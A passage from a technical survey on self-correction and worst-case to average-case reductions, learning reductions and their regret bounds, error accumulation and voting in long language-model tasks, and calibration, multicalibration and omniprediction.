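3. Check the result with Freivalds's test, and take another step if it fails.

In the example, nearly every step gives the top-left entry a new random value, so about one step in 101 makes it 0. The method finds the product of a random pair with probability at least 97%. The four-product formula extends the method to every pair, and each trial succeeds with probability at least 88%.

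The program never has to return a completely correct matrix. When all entries are 0 or 1 and arithmetic is modulo 2, guessing gets half the entries right. *Matrix Multiplication Reductions* (Gola, 2024) recovers exact products from a program that gets 51% right, provided its errors go in only one direction. Couteau and colleagues remove that restriction by shuffling rows and columns to move the errors around, then taking a vote for each entry.

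The guarantee is weaker for systems of linear equations. The corrected program handles every right-hand side, but only for almost all coefficient matrices. The solution is not a low-degree polynomial in the coefficients, so no counterpart of the four-product formula is available to cover the remaining matrices.

### Why NP-complete problems resist

Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT are unlikely to have a random self-reduction. Their theorem covers reductions that choose all queries before seeing any answers, with each query's distribution depending only on the length of the input. If 3-SAT had one, a powerful but untrustworthy prover could convince a sceptic that a formula has no solution:

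1. The sceptic runs the reduction many times and sends all the random queries to the prover.
2. The prover answers each query and supplies a solution with every "yes".
3. The sceptic checks the solutions, counts the "yes" answers and completes the reduction.

The prover cannot fake a "yes", so it can lie only by saying "no" about a formula that has a solution. But the sceptic knows what share of random queries should get a "yes". If that share is 30%, about 300 of 1,000 queries should get a "yes", and a prover who hid 100 of them would be caught. The sceptic needs only one such percentage for all formulas of a given length.

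This would give short proofs that formulas have no solution, with the help of a little fixed advice for each formula length. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for every" they need. For example, "is there a move such that for every reply there is a winning move?" has three. After a collapse, three would be enough to express every problem in the hierarchy. Most theorists consider a collapse unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

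The theorem's proof no longer applies if the distribution of the queries depends on the input even by an exponentially small amount, because the expected share of "yes" answers may then differ from one formula to the next. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the theorem to queries that depend on the input in any way, and to average success measured under any distribution that a fast program can sample from. Their sceptic estimates the missing share by hiding queries among others whose answers are already known, so that the prover cannot tell where it would be safe to lie.

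Holenstein and Künzler (2018) explain in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that two routes remain open. A self-corrector might choose its later queries in response to earlier answers. Some known reductions for problems about lattices (regular grids of points) do this, but those problems are unlikely to be NP-hard. A self-corrector might also use the program's code, not only its answers. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) traces progress on this second route to a 2018 result by Shuichi Hirahara. Hirahara later proved that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, every problem in it can be solved in time 2^(O(n/log n)) on every input. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model cannot use its code.

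### A distribution under which average success is enough

Another approach changes the test distribution instead of masking the question. Levin, and later Li and Vitányi, proved that average success under a single distribution, called the universal distribution, implies success in the worst case. This distribution gives each string x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program, together with its input, that produces x. A string with a short description is therefore likely even if it looks random.

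Suppose a fast algorithm errs with probability at most 1/n³ on strings of length n drawn from this distribution. The theorem, which Bogdanov and Trevisan prove in their survey, states that the algorithm errs on only finitely many strings. It applies to any yes-or-no problem that some program can solve, however slowly. The proof needs only one string per length:

1. If the algorithm errs at length n, take the alphabetically first string on which it does.
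2. "The first string of length n on which this algorithm errs" describes that string. A program can find it by comparing the algorithm's answers with those of the slow, correct program.
3. Only n varies in this description, so it takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant.
4. The string's probability is therefore at least a constant times 1/(n(log₂ n)²). For large n this exceeds 1/n³, which contradicts the assumed error rate.

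A table can store the correct answers for the finitely many exceptions, which gives a fast algorithm that is always right.

A similar argument shows that nobody can draw a test set from this distribution. If a sampling program always finishes, then for each n it gives some string of length n a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and we can find the first such string by trying all the program's possible random choices. That string has a short description, so the universal distribution makes it exponentially more likely than the sampler does. Every such sampler therefore nearly always misses some strings that the theorem depends on.

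### What arithmetic has that ordinary questions lack

Adding a random number modulo 100 is equally likely to turn any input into any of the 100 possible values, so a difficult input looks like any other afterward. No such operation is known for 3-SAT. It would have to turn a particular formula into a random one whose answer still helps with the original.

Self-correction also needs an exact rule that links the answers, and we must know this rule without knowing the answers. Erata, Paradise and colleagues built a system that uses language models to help search for such rules. It found them for 64 of 80 mathematical functions, most of which are defined on the real numbers. The real numbers have no uniform distribution, so masking is only approximate there. For example, if r is uniform between 0 and 1,000, then 10 + r falls outside that range 1% of the time.

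An ordinary question such as "which treaty ended the Thirty Years' War?" has neither property. We cannot add a random question to it, and no formula recovers "the Peace of Westphalia" from answers about unrelated subjects. Rewording the question keeps its subject, so a model that has the fact wrong may give the same wrong answer to every wording, in which case a majority vote would also be wrong.

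A self-corrector can still help a language model with arithmetic modulo 100, provided a separate program masks the inputs and the model's error rate is measured on uniformly random ones. It does not protect against errors when the model is asked directly for 37 × 22.

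## How much accuracy is lost when a hard prediction is built from easier ones?

A self-corrector recovers an answer by querying a program with more questions of the same kind. Engineers more often build a hard prediction from easier ones of a different kind, which researchers call a learning reduction. For example, the one-against-all method recognises a digit by combining ten yes-or-no predictors. A learning reduction can lose accuracy because the predictors' errors add up, or because combining them gives a poor answer even when every predictor is as good as it can be.

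### Retraining on translated examples

Pitt and Warmuth (1990), in *Prediction-preserving reducibility*, transferred learning procedures rather than finished predictors. Their learner sees examples labelled by a hidden rule and has to predict the label of a new example. It doesn't have to write the rule down. Warmuth, in *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning*, describes the two translations that such a reduction needs:

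- The first turns each example into an example of the other problem, and it must be fast.
- The second turns each possible rule into a rule for the other problem that gives the translated examples the same labels. Nobody has to compute this one, since the rule is unknown, but the new rule must not be too long.

Suppose a host accepts only guest lists that meet several secret conditions, each offering up to three alternatives. A learner sees past lists marked "accepted" or "rejected". With ten possible guests there are 1,160 possible conditions, so we replace each list with 1,160 yes-or-no entries recording which conditions it meets. The host's rule is then that certain entries must all be "yes". We can learn this rule easily by starting with all the entries and crossing out any that is "no" for an accepted list.

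The domination constant doesn't matter here, because the learner for the second problem must work under every distribution and trains on the translated examples. Repeating an input is even useful here, although it can ruin an average-case guarantee. One example is a rule that accepts an n-bit input if it fits any of s patterns. A finite automaton, which reads its input once with a fixed number of memory states, needs at least 2^(n/2) states for some of these rules. If we write the input s times in a row, the automaton can check one pattern per copy, and about s·n states are enough. A fast learner for automata would therefore also learn these rules.

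Theorists have mostly used such reductions to show that learning is hard. Kearns and Valiant, for example, proved that a fast learner for automata could break RSA encryption. The positive guarantee requires retraining, so it doesn't apply when someone only queries an already trained language model.

### From yes-or-no answers to a choice

Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005), in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, used reductions to build predictors and bound their errors. Their bounds don't assume that the component predictors make mistakes independently, an assumption they consider hard to justify. If a digit is smudged, for instance, several of the ten predictors are likely to fail together.

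The one-against-all method picks the class whose predictor answers "yes". It picks at random among several "yes" answers, or among all k classes if every answer is "no". Let ε be the average error rate of the k predictors:

1. Each question gets kε wrong yes-or-no answers on average.
2. A single wrong answer does the most harm when the predictor for the correct class answers "no", as all the others do. The random pick is then wrong with probability (k − 1)/k.
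3. The combined error rate is therefore at most kε × (k − 1)/k = (k − 1)ε.

Suppose a program identifies digits by combining ten yes/no classifiers, one per digit, and guesses at random when all ten answer "no". If the classifiers have an average error rate of 1%, the program's error rate can be 9%. This happens when every mistake is a wrong "no" and no two mistakes fall on the same picture.

A wrong "yes" causes fewer errors, because the random pick is then between two classes and is right half the time. In *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that training the predictors to favour "yes" lowers the bound to roughly (k/2)ε, or 5% for ten digits.

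Error-correcting codes give an error bound that doesn't depend on the number of classes, k. We give each class a string of bits such that any two strings differ in half their bits, and train one predictor for each bit position. The combined predictor picks the class whose string is closest to the predicted bits. It can fail only if at least a quarter of the bits are wrong. If the bit predictors have an average error rate of 1%, the combined predictor fails on at most 4% of questions.

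These bounds take ε as given, but the choice of reduction affects how low ε can be. Suppose we sort parcels into small, medium and large using only their length, and each predictor can apply a single cut-off. One cut-off can separate small parcels from the rest, but none can separate medium parcels from both small and large ones. The one-against-all method therefore includes a task that these predictors can't do well. Comparing the classes in pairs avoids this problem, because one cut-off can separate any two classes.

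### Why the bound is empty on noisy problems

Suppose three teams have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of winning a league, and no better information exists. For each team, the best answer to "will this team win?" is "no". These answers are wrong with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the average error rate ε is 1/3. With k = 3 teams, the bound (k − 1)ε is 2/3, which is also the error rate of a random guess. The bound equals the error rate of a random guess whenever no class has a chance above one half, because always answering "no" is then best and has an average error rate of 1/k.

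The combined predictor does perform this badly. It receives three "no" answers and picks a team at random, so it is wrong two times in three, while always picking the favourite would be wrong 60% of the time. Its regret is therefore about 0.067, although each of its parts has zero regret. With ten classes and a favourite just below 0.5, the regret would be almost 0.4.

Splitting the classes into groups can also fail. Suppose we first predict whether one of the two weaker teams will win. The best answer is "yes", which has a probability of 0.6, but we then have to choose one of those teams and are wrong 70% of the time.

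A regret transform gives a better guarantee than a bound on errors. It bounds the regret of the combined predictor by the average regret of its parts, where regret is the error beyond that of the best possible predictor. Unavoidable mistakes therefore don't count against the parts, and if every part is optimal, the combined predictor must be too.

### Asking for probabilities

The one-against-all method satisfies this requirement if each predictor outputs a probability and we pick the class with the highest one. We train the predictors on squared loss, the same measure as the Brier score. In the league example, the best predictors output 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so we pick the favourite.

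Imperfect probability estimates can also reduce accuracy. If the best class has a true probability p*, but the predictors lead us to pick a class with a lower true probability p, our chance of being correct falls by d = p* − p.

1. The stated probability of the chosen class must be at least as high as that of the best class.
2. The smallest errors that achieve this put both stated probabilities halfway between p and p*, so that each is off by d/2 and a tie goes the wrong way.
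3. Regret under squared loss is the square of the error, so these two predictors have a total regret of 2 × (d/2)² = d²/2.
4. The other predictors can be perfect, so the average regret r over all k predictors can be as low as d²/(2k).
5. Solving for d gives a loss of at most √(2kr).

In the league example, stating 0.35 for both the favourite and one rival can cause a wrong pick. The average regret is only 0.0017, and the formula gives √(2 × 3 × 0.0017) ≈ 0.1, which is the difference between 0.4 and 0.3. The bound also holds on average over many questions, because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots.

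Calibration alone would not be enough. If each of the ten predictors always states how common its digit is, all ten are calibrated, but combining them selects the same digit for every picture.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the squared-loss version outperformed the yes-or-no version. The square root in the bound is still a serious weakness when regret is small. For ten classes, an average regret of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.45.

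### Tournaments between classes

*Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) removes the square root by comparing classes in pairs. Its simplest method, the filter tree, is a knockout tournament. In each match, a predictor decides which of two classes is more likely, and that class goes on to the next round. In the league example, the two weaker teams meet first, and the winner then loses to the favourite.

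If a comparison eliminates the more likely class, its regret is the difference between the two classes' probabilities. The final choice's regret is at most the sum of these differences, so it is at most the average regret times the number of rounds. This bound requires training each predictor on the examples that the earlier rounds pass on to it.

A single bad decision in the final can give a knockout tournament the wrong winner. Error-correcting tournaments therefore run several knockouts at the same time, so that a class that loses one can still win another. The winners then meet in a last knockout whose later rounds carry more weight, as if a player had to win several games to advance. The regret is at most 5.5r for up to 2⁶² classes.

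The table compares the bounds at an average regret of r = 0.01 on the yes-or-no questions. The two methods that use probabilities get them from yes-or-no predictors through a further reduction called Probing.

| Method | Bound on regret | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-all with squared loss | √(2kr) | 0.45 | above 1 (no information) |
| Error-correcting codes with probabilities | 4√r | 0.40 | 0.40 |
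| Filter tree | rounds × r | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Error-correcting tournament | 5.5r | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Lower limit for any deterministic reduction | 2r | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For ten classes, the simple knockout has a better bound than the elaborate tournament. The ranking also assumes that r is the same in every row, although each method uses different questions, some harder to learn than others.

Missing feedback makes the loss larger. A website that shows one of ten advertisements can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. In *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*, Beygelzimer and Langford (2008) give a reduction for this problem with a regret of at most (k − 1)r, where k is the number of choices and r is the regret on the yes-or-no questions. For ten advertisements and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.09. They prove that no reduction to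 yes-or-no questions can guarantee less.

### Mistakes that change the next question

In a sequence of decisions, each one affects the situation that comes next. Suppose a program learns to drive by imitating recordings of an expert. Its error rate ε is measured on situations that the expert reached. One bad turn can take the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never was, and the program may then make mistakes at every later step.

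Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the task has T steps, the first mistake comes at any particular step with probability at most ε, and it can spoil that step and all the later ones. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 0.01% per step, a program that never recovers from a mistake makes on average about 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 2 in a task of 200.

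A year later, Ross and Bagnell published a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon. Their method lets the program drive, asks what the expert would have done in each situation the program reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains the program again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the program's mistakes lead to. If the program's error rate in those situations is ε, it makes εT wrong steps on average in a drive of T steps. When ε is 0.0001, that is 0.01 wrong steps in 100 and 0.02 in 200. The filter tree uses the same idea when it trains each round on what the earlier rounds pass on.

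The remedy needs an expert who can answer new questions. The program must also learn to recover from its mistakes, so a low ε may be harder to reach. Counting wrong steps can also understate the harm. If one mistake can raise the total cost by as much as u, the bound becomes uTε. For example, a car that leaves the road may fail for the rest of the trip. Then u is about T, and the bound again grows with the square of the trip's length.

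### Long tasks for language models

Many tasks succeed only if every step is right. If a language model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets 100 steps in a row right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Per-step accuracy alone doesn't determine how many tasks succeed, so it matters a great deal whether errors at different steps are independent. With 100 steps per task and 99% per-step accuracy, no task succeeds if every task contains exactly one wrong step. If 1% of the tasks instead go wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, 99% succeed.

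The error rate may also rise as the task goes on. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a task as a chain of steps in which each step's error rate depends on how much earlier text the model has to take in. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for the first 50 steps and 1.5% for the next 50. Someone who tested only the first half would predict a 61% success rate for the whole task, but the true rate is 37%. Splitting the chain among several agents gives each one a fresh context, but the agents must use part of their budget to write summaries for each other.

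Other tasks allow a model to repair its mistakes, so multiplying the accuracies of the steps underestimates the overall accuracy. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tracked AI agents that had run into at least one error while building financial models. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% of these tasks and finished 45% correctly. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one in 47% but finished only 9% correctly. Since the repair rates were so similar, they are a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed.

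### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to stop errors from accumulating in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier in 2025, when researchers asked reasoning models to write out whole solutions, success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

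Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model:

1. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes the resulting position to the next call.

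The system solved the puzzle without a single error.

To see why a small lead is enough, suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as large. The right answer therefore wins with probability

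1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. For the task with 100 steps and 99% accuracy, a lead of three raises the chance of success from 37% to 99.99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works well here because each call covers only one move. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that covered 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system would need a huge number of calls before any answer gained a lead in the vote.

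### When voting fails

The calculation assumes that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one at every step, and that votes on the same step are independent. If a step has p = 0.4, voting lowers accuracy. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But that sample had less than a 1% chance of including any given one of the million steps, and a single step that the model gets wrong more than half the time would probably ruin the whole solution. In the full run, more steps than expected began with two wrong votes, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these repeated errors.

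The experiment also depended on a good decomposition. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, so the result shows reliable execution of a known plan. Someone planning a merger, for example, would first have to break the task into steps that small.

*LEAD* (2026), a follow-up study, compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In larger versions of Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps. The models kept making the same mistakes on those steps, so extra votes didn't help.

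The hard steps often differed from one model to another, which suggests combining several models, though this helps only as far as their errors differ. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations between open-weight models from different families. For models with 80% accuracy, it calculates that a majority vote among an unlimited number of them would still have an error rate of roughly 4% to 18%, which is 21% to 90% of a single model's error rate.

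As in self-correction, a reliable check would help more than extra votes, because one right answer would then be enough. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of agent networks with checks that never approve a wrong answer. It treats the million-step system as a similar design that relies on repeated sampling instead of such checks.

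## When does calibration survive a change of question?

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, survives some changes of question but not others. The simplest change that can preserve it is merging several outcomes into one.

### Merging outcomes

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches. The forecasts are fully calibrated if, among all matches with the same three numbers, the three results occur with exactly those frequencies. To get the chance that the home team avoids defeat, we add the first two numbers. The sum is calibrated too:

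1. Take all matches for which the sum is s, say 0.8. They may have different forecasts, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).
2. Among the matches with any one of these forecasts, the home team avoids defeat 80% of the time, because both results occur as often as stated.
3. The frequency over all these matches is a weighted average of numbers that all equal 0.8, so it is 0.8 as well.

The last step uses the law of total expectation. If M is the merged event, v the full forecast, and s the sum of the probabilities v gives to the merged classes, then P(M | s) = E[P(M | v) | s] = s. The argument works for any number of classes and any way of merging them. It covers a composed predictor that adds up the class probabilities, but not a language model asked directly whether the home team will avoid defeat.

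Full calibration is hard to check. With ten classes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and each needs its own sample of questions. Researchers therefore often check only the class with the highest probability, but this weaker property may not hold after classes are merged. Suppose the forecast is always (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the classes occur with frequencies 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The top class is calibrated, but merging the first two classes gives a forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens 60% of the time.

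Checking every class separately isn't enough either. In this invented example with four classes, each forecast applies to a third of the questions.

| Forecast | Actual frequencies | First two merged: forecast | First two merged: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

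The forecast for the first class is 0.3 in two rows, where its frequencies are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The other classes average out in the same way, so each is calibrated by itself, but the merged forecasts are all wrong. This can't happen with three classes, because merging two of them is equivalent to asking whether the third occurs.

### Two events at once

Calibrated forecasts for two events only loosely constrain the chance that both happen. Suppose both forecasts are always 0.5 and each event happens half the time, so both forecasts are calibrated. If the events are victories by rival candidates for the same seat, they never happen together. If they are "it rains" and "the street gets wet", they may always happen together, so both happen half the time. If they are heads on two fair coin tosses, both happen a quarter of the time.

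In general, if two events have chances p and q, the chance that both happen is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. If each event has a chance of 0.95, the chance of both is between 0.90 and 0.95, which may be precise enough. With 20 such events, the chance that all of them happen can be anything from 0 to 0.95.

If a forecast is fully calibrated over the four combinations of two events (both, only the first, only the second, neither), adding the probabilities of the combinations that include an event gives a calibrated probability for that event alone. Calibration on each event separately does not guarantee calibration on the combinations. For 20 events, a forecast over the combinations would have to cover more than a million of them.

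### A different mix of questions

Suppose a forecaster always gives a probability of 0.5 on two equally common groups of questions. The event happens 30% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, so it happens half the time overall and the forecast is calibrated. A new task draws only on the first group. Each of its questions is twice as likely as before, so the domination constant is only 2. But the calibration error, the average gap between the forecast and the actual frequency, rises from 0 to 0.2.

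Levin's condition would limit an error rate to twice its old value, so a rate of zero would stay zero. The proof fails for calibration because it requires errors that add up, and calibration allows errors to cancel. Here the forecast is 0.2 too high in one group and 0.2 too low in the other, and these errors cancel only while the groups are equally common. If the first group's share rises from 50% to 60%, the domination constant is only 1.2, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.04.

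Low regret under the Brier score gives calibration some protection when the question changes, because this regret averages squared gaps between forecasts and true chances, and squared gaps can't cancel. If the regret on the old task is r, the domination constant is c, and the true chances stay the same, then the regret on the new task is at most c·r and the calibration error is at most √(c·r). In the example, r is 0.04 and c is 2, so the bound is √0.08, or about 0.28. But an evaluator can rarely use this bound, because estimating r requires knowing the true chance for each kind of question.

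### Calibration within many groups

If we know which groups might matter, we can require calibration within each one. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated for a family of groups if it is calibrated, up to a small error, on every group in the family. They were concerned about discrimination. A lender could assign every member of a community the same probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. This forecast would be calibrated for the community, but if the average were too low to qualify for a loan, the creditworthy members would be refused too.

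The groups may overlap, and each can be defined by a rule such as "under 30, employed and living in a city". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly finds a group and a forecast value where the average outcome differs from the forecast, then changes those forecasts to the average outcome. Moving a fraction m of the forecasts by a gap g lowers the Brier score by m·g². In the two-group example, correcting 0.5 to 0.3 in one group and to 0.7 in the other lowers the score by 0.02 each time, from 0.25 to 0.21. The score can't fall below zero, so the process ends, and the corrections never make the predictor less accurate by this measure.

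The corrected predictor stays calibrated on a new task that draws only on one of the listed groups. The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted groups, and the error bound is useful only for groups that are reasonably common in the original data.

Finding a group that needs correction can take a lot of computation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. That task is to find a rule that does slightly better than guessing, without assuming that any rule in the family fits the data well.

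Multicalibration also needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a calibration error of ε requires about 1/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million examples instead of 10,000. Plain calibration needs fewer because a predictor can always output the overall average. The 1/ε³ figure applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, it is enough to estimate the average in every overlap, which takes about 1/ε² examples times the number of overlaps (up to 1,024 for ten groups).

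Until recently, the methods that needed only 1/ε³ examples produced randomized predictors, so two identical loan applicants could get different forecasts. Drawing one forecast at random for each input and keeping it can break calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one for which the event never happens and one for which it always does. On the first input, the predictor gives 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise. On the second, it gives 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise. The event happens a third of the time when the forecast is 1/3 and two thirds of the time when it is 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if each input keeps one of these forecasts permanently, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

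Noarov and Roth solve this by estimating a range for the true chance on each input. The range is narrow for common inputs and wide for rare ones, and the random forecasts must stay close to it. Fixing the coin tosses then does little harm. The resulting predictor is deterministic and needs about 1/ε³ examples, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for earlier deterministic methods.

### Estimating an average in a new population

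A hospital that has studied its own patients may want to estimate the average outcome at another hospital. The usual method, propensity scoring, reweights the original data to resemble the new population, and analysts must repeat it for each new population. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) train one predictor on the original data and average its predictions over the new patients. They call a predictor universally adaptable if its estimate of the average outcome in any new population is nearly as accurate as one from propensity scoring.

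Their proof relies on a short identity. Let w(x) be the factor by which input x is more common in the new population than in the old one, f(x) the forecast and Y the outcome. Then

average of (Y − f) in the new population = average of w·(Y − f) in the old one.

If the predictor keeps the right-hand side below α for every w in some family, its estimate is off by at most α in every population the family describes. The largest value of w is the domination constant. In the two-group example, w is 2 on the first group and 0 on the second, so the right-hand side is ½ × 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.2. A predictor trained to satisfy the condition for this w could not have forecast 0.5.

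The guarantee requires that the outcome depend on the input in the same way in both populations and that the family contain something close to the true w. It covers only the overall average. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time when the forecast is 0.9 and 30% of the time when it is 0.1. If both forecasts are equally common, the average forecast matches the event's overall rate, although neither forecast is calibrated.

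Calibration itself carries over if a stronger condition holds. The forecasts must have no bias on the old data, at any forecast value, after we weight the questions by w times membership in each group of interest. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a theorem on transferring multicalibration to a new mix of inputs in this way.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on two US health surveys with about 20,000 adults each. Within 15 years, 27.7% of the first sample and 17.6% of the second had died, so using the first figure for the second population would overestimate its death rate by 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary machine-learning predictor reduced it to 1.1, and the same predictor after multicalibration reduced it to 0.5. Among people aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% had died, multicalibration reduced the predictor's error from 6.0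 points to 1.8.

Another test, on voting, exaggerated the difference between two survey populations. One version of the method used decision trees to find biased groups. It did well when a decision tree described the difference between the populations but made considerable errors when a logistic formula did, so the choice of family matters in practice.

If a new treatment halves mortality among the elderly, reweighting old records can't reveal the change, because the same kinds of patients now have different outcomes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such cases by defining groups by the outcome as well as the input. The family must then include every ratio of new to old joint probabilities of input and outcome, so the developer has to anticipate, in effect, how the relationship between the two might change.

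### One forecast for different decisions

People who use the same forecast may care about different errors. Suppose an umbrella seller loses 3 by stocking up for a dry day and 7 by having no stock on a wet one. If the chance of rain is p, stocking up costs 3(1 − p) on average and not stocking costs 7p, so the seller should stock up when p is above 0.3.

In the earlier weather example, it rains on 80% of cloudy days and 20% of clear ones. The fifty-fifty forecaster is calibrated, but a seller who relies on it stocks up every day, at an average cost of 1.5. Stocking up only on cloudy days lowers the average cost to 1.0. A seller who relies on the graded forecaster, which gives 0.8 or 0.2, also stocks up only on cloudy days.

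Gopalan and colleagues introduced a guarantee against such losses in *Omnipredictors* (2021). They fix a family of loss functions and a benchmark class of rules. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for each loss in the family, we can turn its forecasts into actions that do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for that loss. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which loss from the family a user will have.

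Multicalibration with respect to the rules is enough, provided each loss is convex (averaging two actions never costs more than the average of their costs) and changes gradually with the action:

1. Take all questions with the same forecast v. The event happens in a fraction v of them.
2. A rule may choose different actions for these questions. Replace its actions by their average over the questions where the event happens, and separately over those where it doesn't. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the cost.
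3. Multicalibration makes these two averages nearly equal, because otherwise the rule would contain information about the outcome that the forecast lacks.
4. The rule therefore does hardly better than a single action for all these questions. The user can work out the best single action from v and the loss.

Omniprediction allows the loss to change but not the distribution of questions. It also compares the predictor only with the benchmark class, so it guarantees little if every rule in that class is poor. Noarov and Roth also discuss panprediction, which requires the same guarantee within each of many groups.

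Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so achieving omniprediction through multicalibration uses more data than necessary. They give a direct method for proper losses, such as the Brier score, for which stating the true probability is the best strategy. Noarov and Roth extend deterministic predictors to much broader families of losses. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² times a measure of the complexity of the losses and rules.

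These results mostly concern yes-or-no outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) covers outcomes with more than two classes. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) also requires the predictor to have a simple form built from linear scores, which are weighted sums of an input's features.

### Why some language models are calibrated

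In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models' probabilities for the letters in multiple-choice questions were often well calibrated. Open questions are harder to assess because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. If a model were fully calibrated over all strings, the merging argument would make it calibrated over meanings too, but there are too many strings for anyone to establish that a model is calibrated over all of them.

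Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over meanings directly in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then the largest group is correct for, for example, 70% of the questions with 70% confidence. This covers only the largest group, so it doesn't justify adding the shares of two groups.

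Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and training penalizes it for giving the actual text a low probability. Suppose its confidence is 70% on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Scaling the top group's probability down to 60% would lower the penalty by about 0.03 bits per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its penalty. They then assume that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn.

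Such an adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will divide among meanings. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation. For this step and for the assumption about training, the paper proves only weaker versions. The theory makes three predictions:

- Base models that answer at once should be calibrated.
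- Training on human preferences or other rewards can break calibration, because it doesn't use the same penalty.
- Reasoning step by step before answering can also break it, because the model can't predict its final answer at the start.

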